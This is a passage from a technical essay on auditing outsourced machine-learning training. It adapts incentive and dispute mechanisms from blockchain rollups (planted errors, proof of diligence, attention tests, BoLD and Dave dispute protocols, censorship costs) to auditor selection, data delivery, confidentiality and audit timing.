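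A planted error and a correct answer both appear only as hashes, so nobody can tell them apart without doing the computation. Planting an error therefore doesn't require a second computation. To plant one in training, the trainer would send the auditors a random number in place of its Merkle root, and the model would have to stay sealed until the auditors had answered.

The drawback is the amount of money needed. If one task in 1,000 contains a planted error, the jackpot must be at least 1,000 times the cost of a check, or $100 million if each check is a $100,000 rerun. TrueBit never pays out more than a third of its jackpot fund at once, so the fund would have to hold $300 million. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that clients would pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of each task, enough to pay for 5 to 50 complete reruns.

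A client could plant errors more often. If one in ten jobs had a planted error, the jackpot for a lone auditor would need to be only $1 million. But Landis warns that if only certain parties plant errors, such as the foundation behind a blockchain, checkers may look only at the results those parties submit. Someone also has to cover any deposits lost over planted errors.

Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of the jackpot the "Achilles' heel" of their system. If k checkers challenge a planted error, each receives the jackpot divided by 2ᵏ⁻¹, so two challengers get half each and five get a sixteenth each. This discourages one person from claiming several shares under different names. But an attacker can abuse the rule by checking honestly until a planted error turns up, then challenging it under a hundred names. The jackpot shrinks to almost nothing, genuine checkers leave because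 their work no longer pays, and the attacker submits a false result that nobody examines. Teutsch and Reitwießner therefore advise checkers to decide whether to stay based on the tax rate and the number of competitors, not the latest payout. A client who knows its auditors by name can avoid this attack more simply by allowing each auditor one challenge.

### Proof that the auditor did the work

*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that pays checkers for evidence that they did the computation. Each checker, called a watchtower, reruns a batch of rollup transactions and records all the intermediate states. It puts these into a Merkle tree, whose root nobody can know without doing the computation. The watchtower then combines the root with its own secret key to produce a number that looks random but that others can verify. If the number falls below a set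 limit, the watchtower wins a bounty. Because the keys differ, a watchtower can't reuse another's winning number.

The bounty has to be larger than the cost of the check divided by the chance of winning. With a 10% chance and a $100,000 rerun, it would have to exceed $1 million. Other watchtowers compare each published number with their own root and earn a reward for exposing a false one, and the cheat loses its deposit. Sheng and colleagues prove that, under these rules, doing the work is the best choice for each watchtower whatever the others do, as long as the watchtowers act separately. If watchtowers can bind one another to a shared false root, they earn more by skipping the work together, so Sheng and colleagues add a reward for whistleblowers.

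They also consider watchtowers that share honest work, with one doing the computation and selling the root to the others for less than a check would cost them. If all the others buy, the seller can save the cost of the computation by selling a random number instead, and nobody will notice. Sheng and colleagues show that this arrangement has no stable outcome in fixed strategies.

The system ran on an Ethereum test network, where ten operators watched two rollups with little extra computation. This is good evidence that the software works, but it tests the incentives much less than real fraud would.

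*VeriLLM* (2025), which covers the use of trained language models, has checkers commit to their intermediate results before they learn which parts they must reveal. It also sends checks in the same format as ordinary requests, so a worker can't tell which requests it can neglect.

### Attention tests

Attention tests require checkers to show at unpredictable times that they have done the work, and penalise those who can't. In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, the party making a claim first keeps its result hidden and publishes a random challenge. Each checker combines the challenge with its secret key and the result it has computed, and the outcome determines whether it must post a short reply or stay silent. A checker that skipped the computation can't copy the hidden result, so it doesn't know which to do, and it loses its deposit if it chooses wrongly. A correct reply earns a payment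 large enough to make up for earlier checks that called for no reply.

Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes a simpler test, which carries a penalty but no reward. After a rollup publishes the Merkle root of its new state, a smart contract occasionally picks one of N checkers at random. The checker must quickly supply the two hashes directly below the root. If the contract runs a test with probability t and failing it costs F, checking is worthwhile as long as

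K ≤ tF/N.

Lee estimates that a rollup checker spends about $600 a month, or 14 cents for every ten-minute period. With ten checkers and a penalty of $498, the contract needs to run a test in only 0.28% of periods, so each checker faces one about every 75 days. The result holds even if a dishonest operator can prevent tests whenever it cheats, because checkers have to do the work before they know whether they will be tested.

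The condition makes honest checking a stable outcome, but the checkers may not reach it. A lazy checker might also pass the test by getting the two hashes from someone else, or by doing the computation only after the contract has picked it. Waiting to compute may be feasible for ten minutes of transactions, but not for a training run that takes weeks.

### What experience with rollups can show

Landis wrote in 2023 that the verifier's dilemma had "yet to become a practical problem" for rollups, because the existing ones still relied on a central operator to post results. A period without successful fraud under such operators is weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could post results.

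A low number of challenges is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that operators are honest, that checkers are inactive, or both. Lee points out that a checker that finds nothing wrong leaves almost no trace on the blockchain, so a diligent checker looks the same as one that has stopped working.

Some people check rollups without being paid. Landis mentions frequent users who want to protect their own transactions, and traders and developers who need the data that a checking node provides. Tas and colleagues add the applications and lenders that would lose money if a false result were accepted. In outsourced training, the client is usually the only party with a similar reason to check, and it can't rerun the training itself.

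### Which remedies suit training

The remedies for rollups rely on cheap, frequent checks. A checker that handles 4,320 periods a month can accept rare jackpots or penalties because they average out, but an auditor may do only a few large reruns a year. Under Lee's condition, with five auditors, one test per job and a rerun that costs $100,000, the penalty would have to be at least $500,000, about a thousand times as much as in the rollup example.

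Making the check cheaper is difficult. According to *It Takes Two* (2024), even a recent scheme for checking training that aims only to make cheating unprofitable has to repeat at least a constant number of epochs. An auditor could replay a random 1% of the steps for $1,000, but a trainer who altered a single batch would then have only a 1% chance of being caught. With the $600,000 gain assumed above, deterring that trainer would require a deposit of about $59 million.

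For a complete rerun, the best solution is probably to pay every auditor in full for every job, but only in return for proof of the work. The client could combine ideas from *Proof of Diligence* and the attention test by Mamageishvili and Felten:

1. The trainer commits to its Merkle root without revealing it, by publishing a hash of the root and a random number.
2. Each auditor reruns the job and commits to its own root in the same way, adding its name so that nobody can reuse its commitment.
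3. After the deadline, everyone reveals their roots, and the referee settles any dispute.
4. The client pays each auditor whose root proves correct.

An auditor that has done nothing has no root to submit, and an honest one earns its fee even if trainers never cheat. This removes the verifier's dilemma but requires n complete reruns. Occasional bounties have little advantage here because they mainly save the cost of posting many proofs on a blockchain, which is tiny compared with the cost of a rerun.

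The procedure still can't distinguish an auditor that computed the root from one that obtained it elsewhere, and a trainer that has cheated would willingly give its root to a lazy auditor. To counter this, the client could secretly swap one batch for another in the trainer's copy of the specification in, say, one job out of five. An auditor that submits the trainer's root in such a job gives the wrong answer and loses its deposit. At that rate, the deposit would have to exceed $500,000 to make skipping a $100,000 rerun unprofitable. The client would also need to give the referee a sealed note of the swap beforehand, so that an honest trainer isn't punished for it.

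The swap would not expose four auditors who bought their root from a fifth that did the rerun. The client would then be paying for five reruns and getting one, and its protection would depend on whether the fifth auditor was honest.

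## Whether the honest auditor gets the data and is heard in time

An honest auditor can't do the rerun without the data. Its finding also helps little if the referee never receives it, or receives it after the client has deployed the model.

### What the trainer must hand over

An auditor can get the dataset and training settings from the client, but in the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues only the trainer can supply the random seeds, rounding logs and interval between checkpoints. A trainer that withholds any of these faces a penalty, and one that refuses to reveal a node of its Merkle tree within a set time can count as having failed the audit.

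A trainer that stays silent during an audit loses. This rule is less useful when the trainer fine-tunes a closed model, because the trainer can then limit the audit to auditors it trusts with the weights.

### How a veto changes the assumption

Suppose the client proposes n + v auditors and the trainer may reject v of them, leaving n. In the worst case, the trainer knows which auditors are honest and rejects those first. An honest auditor then remains only if at least v + 1 of the n + v proposed auditors are honest, and this requirement replaces the 1-of-n assumption.

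The table shows the effect when five auditors remain and each proposed auditor is honest with probability h, independently of the others.

| Rejections allowed | Auditors proposed | Honest ones needed | Chance at h = 70% | Chance at h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 99.8% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 98.9% | 89.1% |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 97.1% | 77.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 85.0% | 37.7% |

Letting the trainer reject one or two auditors does little harm if most auditors are honest. If the trainer can reject five, the client needs an honest majority among the auditors it proposed, which is the condition the 1-of-n scheme was meant to avoid. A trainer with unlimited rejections can keep rejecting auditors until only those it controls are left, or reject everyone.

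The client can limit the damage by agreeing on the auditors and the confidentiality terms before it signs the contract, while it can still go to another trainer. It could also let the trainer reject an auditor only for stated reasons, such as that the auditor sells a competing model.

### When files fail to arrive

Blockchain developers have a similar problem with missing data. In *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs*, Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin (2018) consider light clients, programs that download only a short header for each block of transactions. A light client relies on at least one honest full node, a computer that checks every transaction, to send it proof of any fraud. But whoever produces a block can publish the header and withhold some of the transactions. The full nodes then lack the data they need to prove fraud, and a few missing bytes are enough to hide an invalid transaction.

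Missing data is harder to judge than a wrong result. Suppose the auditor complains that the trainer never sent the rounding logs for steps 60,000 to 62,000, and the trainer sends them an hour later. The referee can't tell whether the trainer was stalling or had already sent the logs on time to an auditor that lied about it. If the referee penalises the trainer for every such complaint, a hostile auditor can ruin an honest trainer, but if it penalises the auditor instead, honest auditors will stop reporting missing files.

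*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) describes a related problem on blockchains. When a party misses a deadline, the referee can't tell whether the party is honest and someone blocked its messages, or dishonest and stayed silent on purpose.

For blockchains, Al-Bassam and colleagues replace the accusation with a test that every light client can run. The producer has to add redundant pieces to the block, so that anyone can reconstruct the whole from a part. To make any of the data unrecoverable, it must then withhold about a quarter of all the pieces. Each light client requests s pieces at random and accepts the block only if all of them arrive. The chance that it notices the gap is about

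1 − (3/4)ˢ

which is 99% for 16 requests. The clients also pass on the pieces they receive, so that honest full nodes can rebuild the block. This requires enough clients. With 20 requests each, the number needed ranges from 69 to about 4,500, depending on how finely the producer divides the block.

An audit of training can't use this method, because it has only a few participants and the client's data and the trainer's weights are usually confidential. But the client can make delivery visible more simply by having the trainer send every file through the referee or an escrow agent. The agent checks each file against the hash the trainer committed to, records when it arrived and passes it on, so the agent can see directly if a file is missing.

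The agent needs storage and a good connection but no accelerators. The 7.5-terabyte log for the ResNet-50 run would take about 17 hours to send over a one-gigabit line. But the client and the trainer have to trust one more party. The client relies on the agent to record deliveries accurately, and the trainer relies on it to keep the trainer's files secret.

### Auditing without releasing the weights

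A trainer that won't send its weights to anyone could invite the auditors to its own premises. But if they use the trainer's machines, the trainer controls the output and could manipulate one system to show all five auditors the same false hash. The auditors could instead bring their own machines and erase them under supervision before leaving. This would protect the weights without giving the trainer control of the rerun, but moving enough hardware for a large job would be expensive.

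A cheaper option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement of the program it ran and whose contents the owner should not be able to read or change. According to Srivastava and colleagues, training inside one, for example on NVIDIA's H100, is slower, and the client loses all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one processor. A trainer that keeps the processors in its own building has plenty of time to attempt that extraction.

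Several servers can also run a computation together without any of them seeing the input. To hide the number 7, for example, its owner could split it into two shares, a random number such as 52 and then 55, and give one to each of two servers. The shares add up to 107, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 100, but neither share alone reveals anything about the input. To add hidden numbers, each server can add its shares on its own, and the servers can multiply hidden numbers by exchanging messages. With n servers, the input stays secret as long as at least one keeps its share to itself, which is a 1-of-n assumption about secrecy.

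Correctness is much more fragile under the same arrangement, because a single server can spoil the result by altering its share. Some protocols detect the alteration, but then any server can halt the audit. The arithmetic is also exact, so reproducing the rounding of an ordinary training run bit for bit would take much more work. Even without that, Srivastava and colleagues estimate that a protocol for the private use of GPT-2, adapted to training, would take about 40 times as long as their rerun method and 10,000 times as much data. For large jobs, a rerun by an auditor that sees the weights is still the only practical choice.

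### One honest party against many false claims

In a system that anyone can join, an attacker can submit many false results under different names, and an honest party may have to defeat them all. Nehab and colleagues describe the options in the original work on refereed delegation. If the referee takes the disputes one at a time, the attacker can delay the outcome indefinitely. If the referee takes them all at once, the honest party may run out of money or computing power. Limiting the number of participants avoids both problems but may exclude the only honest one.

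Nehab and colleagues therefore define "one honest player" as a unit of the resources spent on defending the correct result, rather than as a person. An honest auditor that lacks the resources to finish a dispute does not satisfy the 1-of-n assumption.

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in the dispute protocol that the rollup Arbitrum introduced in 2020. The protocol allowed each party only one dispute at a time, so N colluding parties could delay the outcome by roughly 2N challenge periods and would lose N deposits. With a one-week challenge period, ten colluders could delay it by about 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore accepted claims and challenges only from an approved group of just over ten well-known parties.

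### How BoLD and Dave protect the honest party

BoLD, Arbitrum's replacement for that protocol, and Dave, a rival design from the research group Cartesi, both require a party to commit to the whole history of the computation, not just its result. The commitment is the root of a Merkle tree over the intermediate states. At each point in the search, only one answer fits the root, so a dishonest party can't copy the correct claim and then lose on purpose by giving false answers. If it stops answering, any honest party can answer in its place. Honest parties can therefore defend the same claim together without knowing or trusting one another.

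In BoLD, all disputes run at the same time, and a claim wins once it has gone unanswered for long enough. The time limit does not depend on the number of false claims. The limit is seven days according to Arbitrum's documentation, so a challenge on the last day of the seven-day window would delay a result by at most 14 days in total. Arbitrum says BoLD has been live on two of its chains, Arbitrum One and Nova, since 12 February 2025.

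This speed requires large deposits. Recording every state of a long computation would take too long, so the parties begin with a coarse record and make finer ones for the disputed stretch, with a new deposit at each level. Arbitrum recommends 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) for the initial claim, about $9 million at the price it used in October 2024, then 555 and 79 ether at the finer levels. Honest parties can pool their money and get it back when they win. With these deposits, attackers have to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. Raising that ratio to 1,000 to 1 would require an initial deposit of a million ether.

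In each round, Dave sorts the claims into small groups, with a recommended size of four, and each claim has a dispute with the other three in its group. A claim that fails to win all three disputes receives a mark and drops out after 21 marks. Dave doesn't eliminate a claim for a single missed deadline because someone may have blocked its defender's messages. Nehab and colleagues assume that an attacker can block messages for one week in total, and making an honest party miss a deadline uses up at least eight hours of that week. Since a week contains 21 periods of eight hours, a claim with 21 marks must belong to a party that stayed silent by choice.

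The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, because each round moves roughly three quarters of the false claims closer to elimination.

| Protocol | Time to settle the dispute | Deposit on the correct claim | Disputes an honest party fights at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum's first protocol | About 2N weeks against N colluding parties | One from each honest party | One |
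| BoLD | One week, however many false claims there are | 3,600 ether between all honest parties, plus deposits at finer levels | All of them |
| Dave | 22 days against 16 false claims, 35 days against a million | 3 ether | Three |

The times for Dave assume that nobody blocks messages. If the attacker uses its full week of blocking, the times rise to 37 and 50 days. The paper's own figures fall within the two to five challenge periods stated in its abstract only if nobody blocks messages and there are at most about a million false claims.

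The two designs differ most in what a defence costs. Nehab and colleagues calculate that against an attack costing 3 million ether, the honest side would need about 465,000 ether in BoLD but only 10 in Dave. They are comparing their own design with a rival's, but Arbitrum's published ratio of 6.46 gives nearly the same figure for BoLD. Dave therefore better protects an honest party with little money, while BoLD would give a well-funded group its answer sooner. The figures for Dave come from a mathematical proof and a computer search for the attacker's best strategy, not from real disputes.

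A later design uses the deposits of defeated liars to pay for the honest party's next disputes. In *BATTLE for Bitcoin*, Lerner and Futoransky (2025) report that this keeps the honest party's starting capital constant however many challengers join, while the number of rounds still grows only logarithmically. Lee points out that such protocols rely on at least one honest, attentive validator.

A client that hires five auditors by name has a much smaller problem, since the auditors and the trainer can submit at most six different results. In *Verde*, with 20 checkpoints at each level, a dispute makes each party repeat about 5.3% of the training, so an honest auditor that had to defeat five false results would repeat about 26%. In an open network with 1,000 false results, disputing each one separately would require the equivalent of 53 complete runs. A knockout tournament would take ten rounds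 and require only about half a run, so a network that lets anyone submit results should use one.

### Why rollups wait about seven days

The challenge period has to be long enough for an honest party to notice an error and make all its moves, even if someone blocks its messages for a while. Alvarez and colleagues set it to at least

C + D

where C is the longest total time for which an attacker can block messages and D is the time the moves take otherwise. For Ethereum they put C at about a week and D at several hours, so almost the entire period is a reserve against blocking.

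Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, explain why the challenge period is a week. An attacker that controlled enough of the money staked on Ethereum could decide which blocks the network accepts, and so keep out any message. Ethereum's community widely believes such an attack could not last more than seven days, because users would respond by moving to a new version of the chain. The major optimistic rollups chose their challenge periods on that basis.

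Allowing a separate week for every move could stretch a dispute to 17 weeks if the honest party had to make 17 moves, as in a search that repeatedly halves 100,000 training steps. Arbitrum's protocols instead give each side a chess-style clock that runs only while that side has to move. The week then covers the whole dispute, because an attacker that has used up its ability to block messages can't use it again on the next move.

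The same idea would suit requests for training data. The contract could allow the trainer a total of, say, seven days of lateness for the entire audit, instead of a long deadline for every file. That would cover an honest trainer's occasional breakdown without letting a dishonest one gain another week with each new request.

### What it costs to block a complaint

An attacker with much less power could pay the people who assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave out the honest party's messages. Berger and colleagues model this as a series of auctions. In each block, the defender offers a payment to have its next move included, and the attacker, who sees the offer, can match it to keep the move out. If the challenge period lasts T blocks and the defender needs N moves, the attacker can be sure of winning only if

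A ≥ D × (T − N + 1) / N

where A is the attacker's budget and D now stands for the defender's. The defender's best plan is simple. It offers D/N in every block, so that it can afford exactly N successes. To stop it, the attacker must win all but N − 1 of the blocks and pay D/N each time.

Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, or 50,400 in seven days. If the defender needs 17 moves, the attacker needs about 3,000 times the defender's budget. If the defender needs only three, the attacker needs about 16,800 times as much. Comparing many checkpoints in each round reduces the number of moves, so it also makes the search much harder to block. Shortening the period to one day would divide both ratios by seven.

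The formula also gives the length of the dispute window that the defender needs. If the attacker has 100 times the defender's money and the defender needs 17 moves, a little over 1,700 blocks, or less than six hours, is enough. Against bribery alone, a window much shorter than a week could therefore be enough for many disputes. The usual seven days protect against an attacker that controls the chain.

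The model assumes that each block has one builder, who takes the higher offer. Berger and colleagues also consider the roughly 2% of builders that follow Ethereum's default rules, and blocks that several builders assemble together. Both make blocking more expensive, and with several builders the budget the attacker needs rises almost in proportion to their number.

If the client acts as referee and accepts complaints directly, an attacker has no block builders to bribe. The confidentiality agreement that the trainer asks each auditor to sign is more likely to prevent a complaint, so it has to allow the auditor to report a mismatch, with the evidence for it, to the client and the referee.

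### How long an audit of training takes

Rollups can use a seven-day window because an honest party can check a claim in hours. In experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, rerunning training with rounding logs took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as an ordinary run. At that rate, an auditor with the same amount of hardware as the trainer would need 39 to 51 days to check a 30-day run, and one with half as much would need roughly twice as long. A seven-day window would close weeks before either auditor could finish.

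The deadline for complaints therefore has to cover delivery of the files, the rerun, the dispute and a reserve for delays. The total is 65 days if delivery takes one day, the rerun takes 51, the dispute takes six (three rounds of two moves, with a day for each move) and seven are held in reserve.

The auditors could finish sooner by starting when the trainer does. The specification already fixes the data and the settings, and the trainer can send its rounding logs as it writes them. The trainer in those experiments also ran 1.2 to 1.4 times slower than usual, so for the 30-day job the auditors would finish only three to nine days after the trainer. In the running example, they would notice the foreign batch shortly after the checkpoint at step 75,000, and the client could stop the run with a quarter of the steps left. To prevent lazy auditors from copying, both sides would have to commit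 to their hashes at each checkpoint before revealing them.

The client can also divide the run among more auditors. If four groups each rerun a quarter of the steps, starting from the beginning or from one of the trainer's checkpoints, a 51-day audit takes about 13 days. With five auditors in each group, the total computation is the same as for five complete reruns. But every group now needs an honest member, because a group of liars could hide an error in its quarter. At h = 70%, the chance that all four groups have one is 0.998⁴, or about 99%. The trainer also has to share complete checkpoints, including the optimizer's state, and 20 auditors will see the weights instead of five.

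### What a late finding is worth

In a rollup, a complaint on the sixth day protects users as well as one on the first, because they can't withdraw their money until the window for complaints has closed. A client can get the same protection by waiting for the audit before paying for or using the model.

Srivastava and colleagues describe a client that calls in an auditor after noticing suspicious behaviour, when the model may already be in use. A late finding can still support a lawsuit or a claim on the trainer's deposit. It deters cheating as well as an early one only if the client still holds the deposit and the trainer has had to keep its logs. The contract should therefore require both until the client can no longer request an audit.

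How much harm a late finding can prevent depends on who has the weights. If the model runs only on the client's servers, the client can switch it off, and an auditor that reran the whole job may be able to supply the correct model at once. The client can't undo what the bad model has already done, such as giving students false information or approving a fraudulent payment. If the client has published the weights, it also can't recall the copies. It can publish the faulty model's hash as a warning, but the hash won't match copies that someone has compressed or trained further, which may still contain a backdoor.

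Waiting also costs the client money. If the model would earn $5,000 a day, a 50-day audit delays $250,000 of income. If the client thinks there is a 1% chance that the trainer cheated, waiting is worthwhile if cheating would cause more than $25 million of harm that the audit could have prevented. Few clients would expect a tutoring model on their own servers to do that much damage in 50 days. Once the weights are released, however, the harm can continue for as long as anyone uses a copy, so the case for finishing the audit before a release is much stronger.
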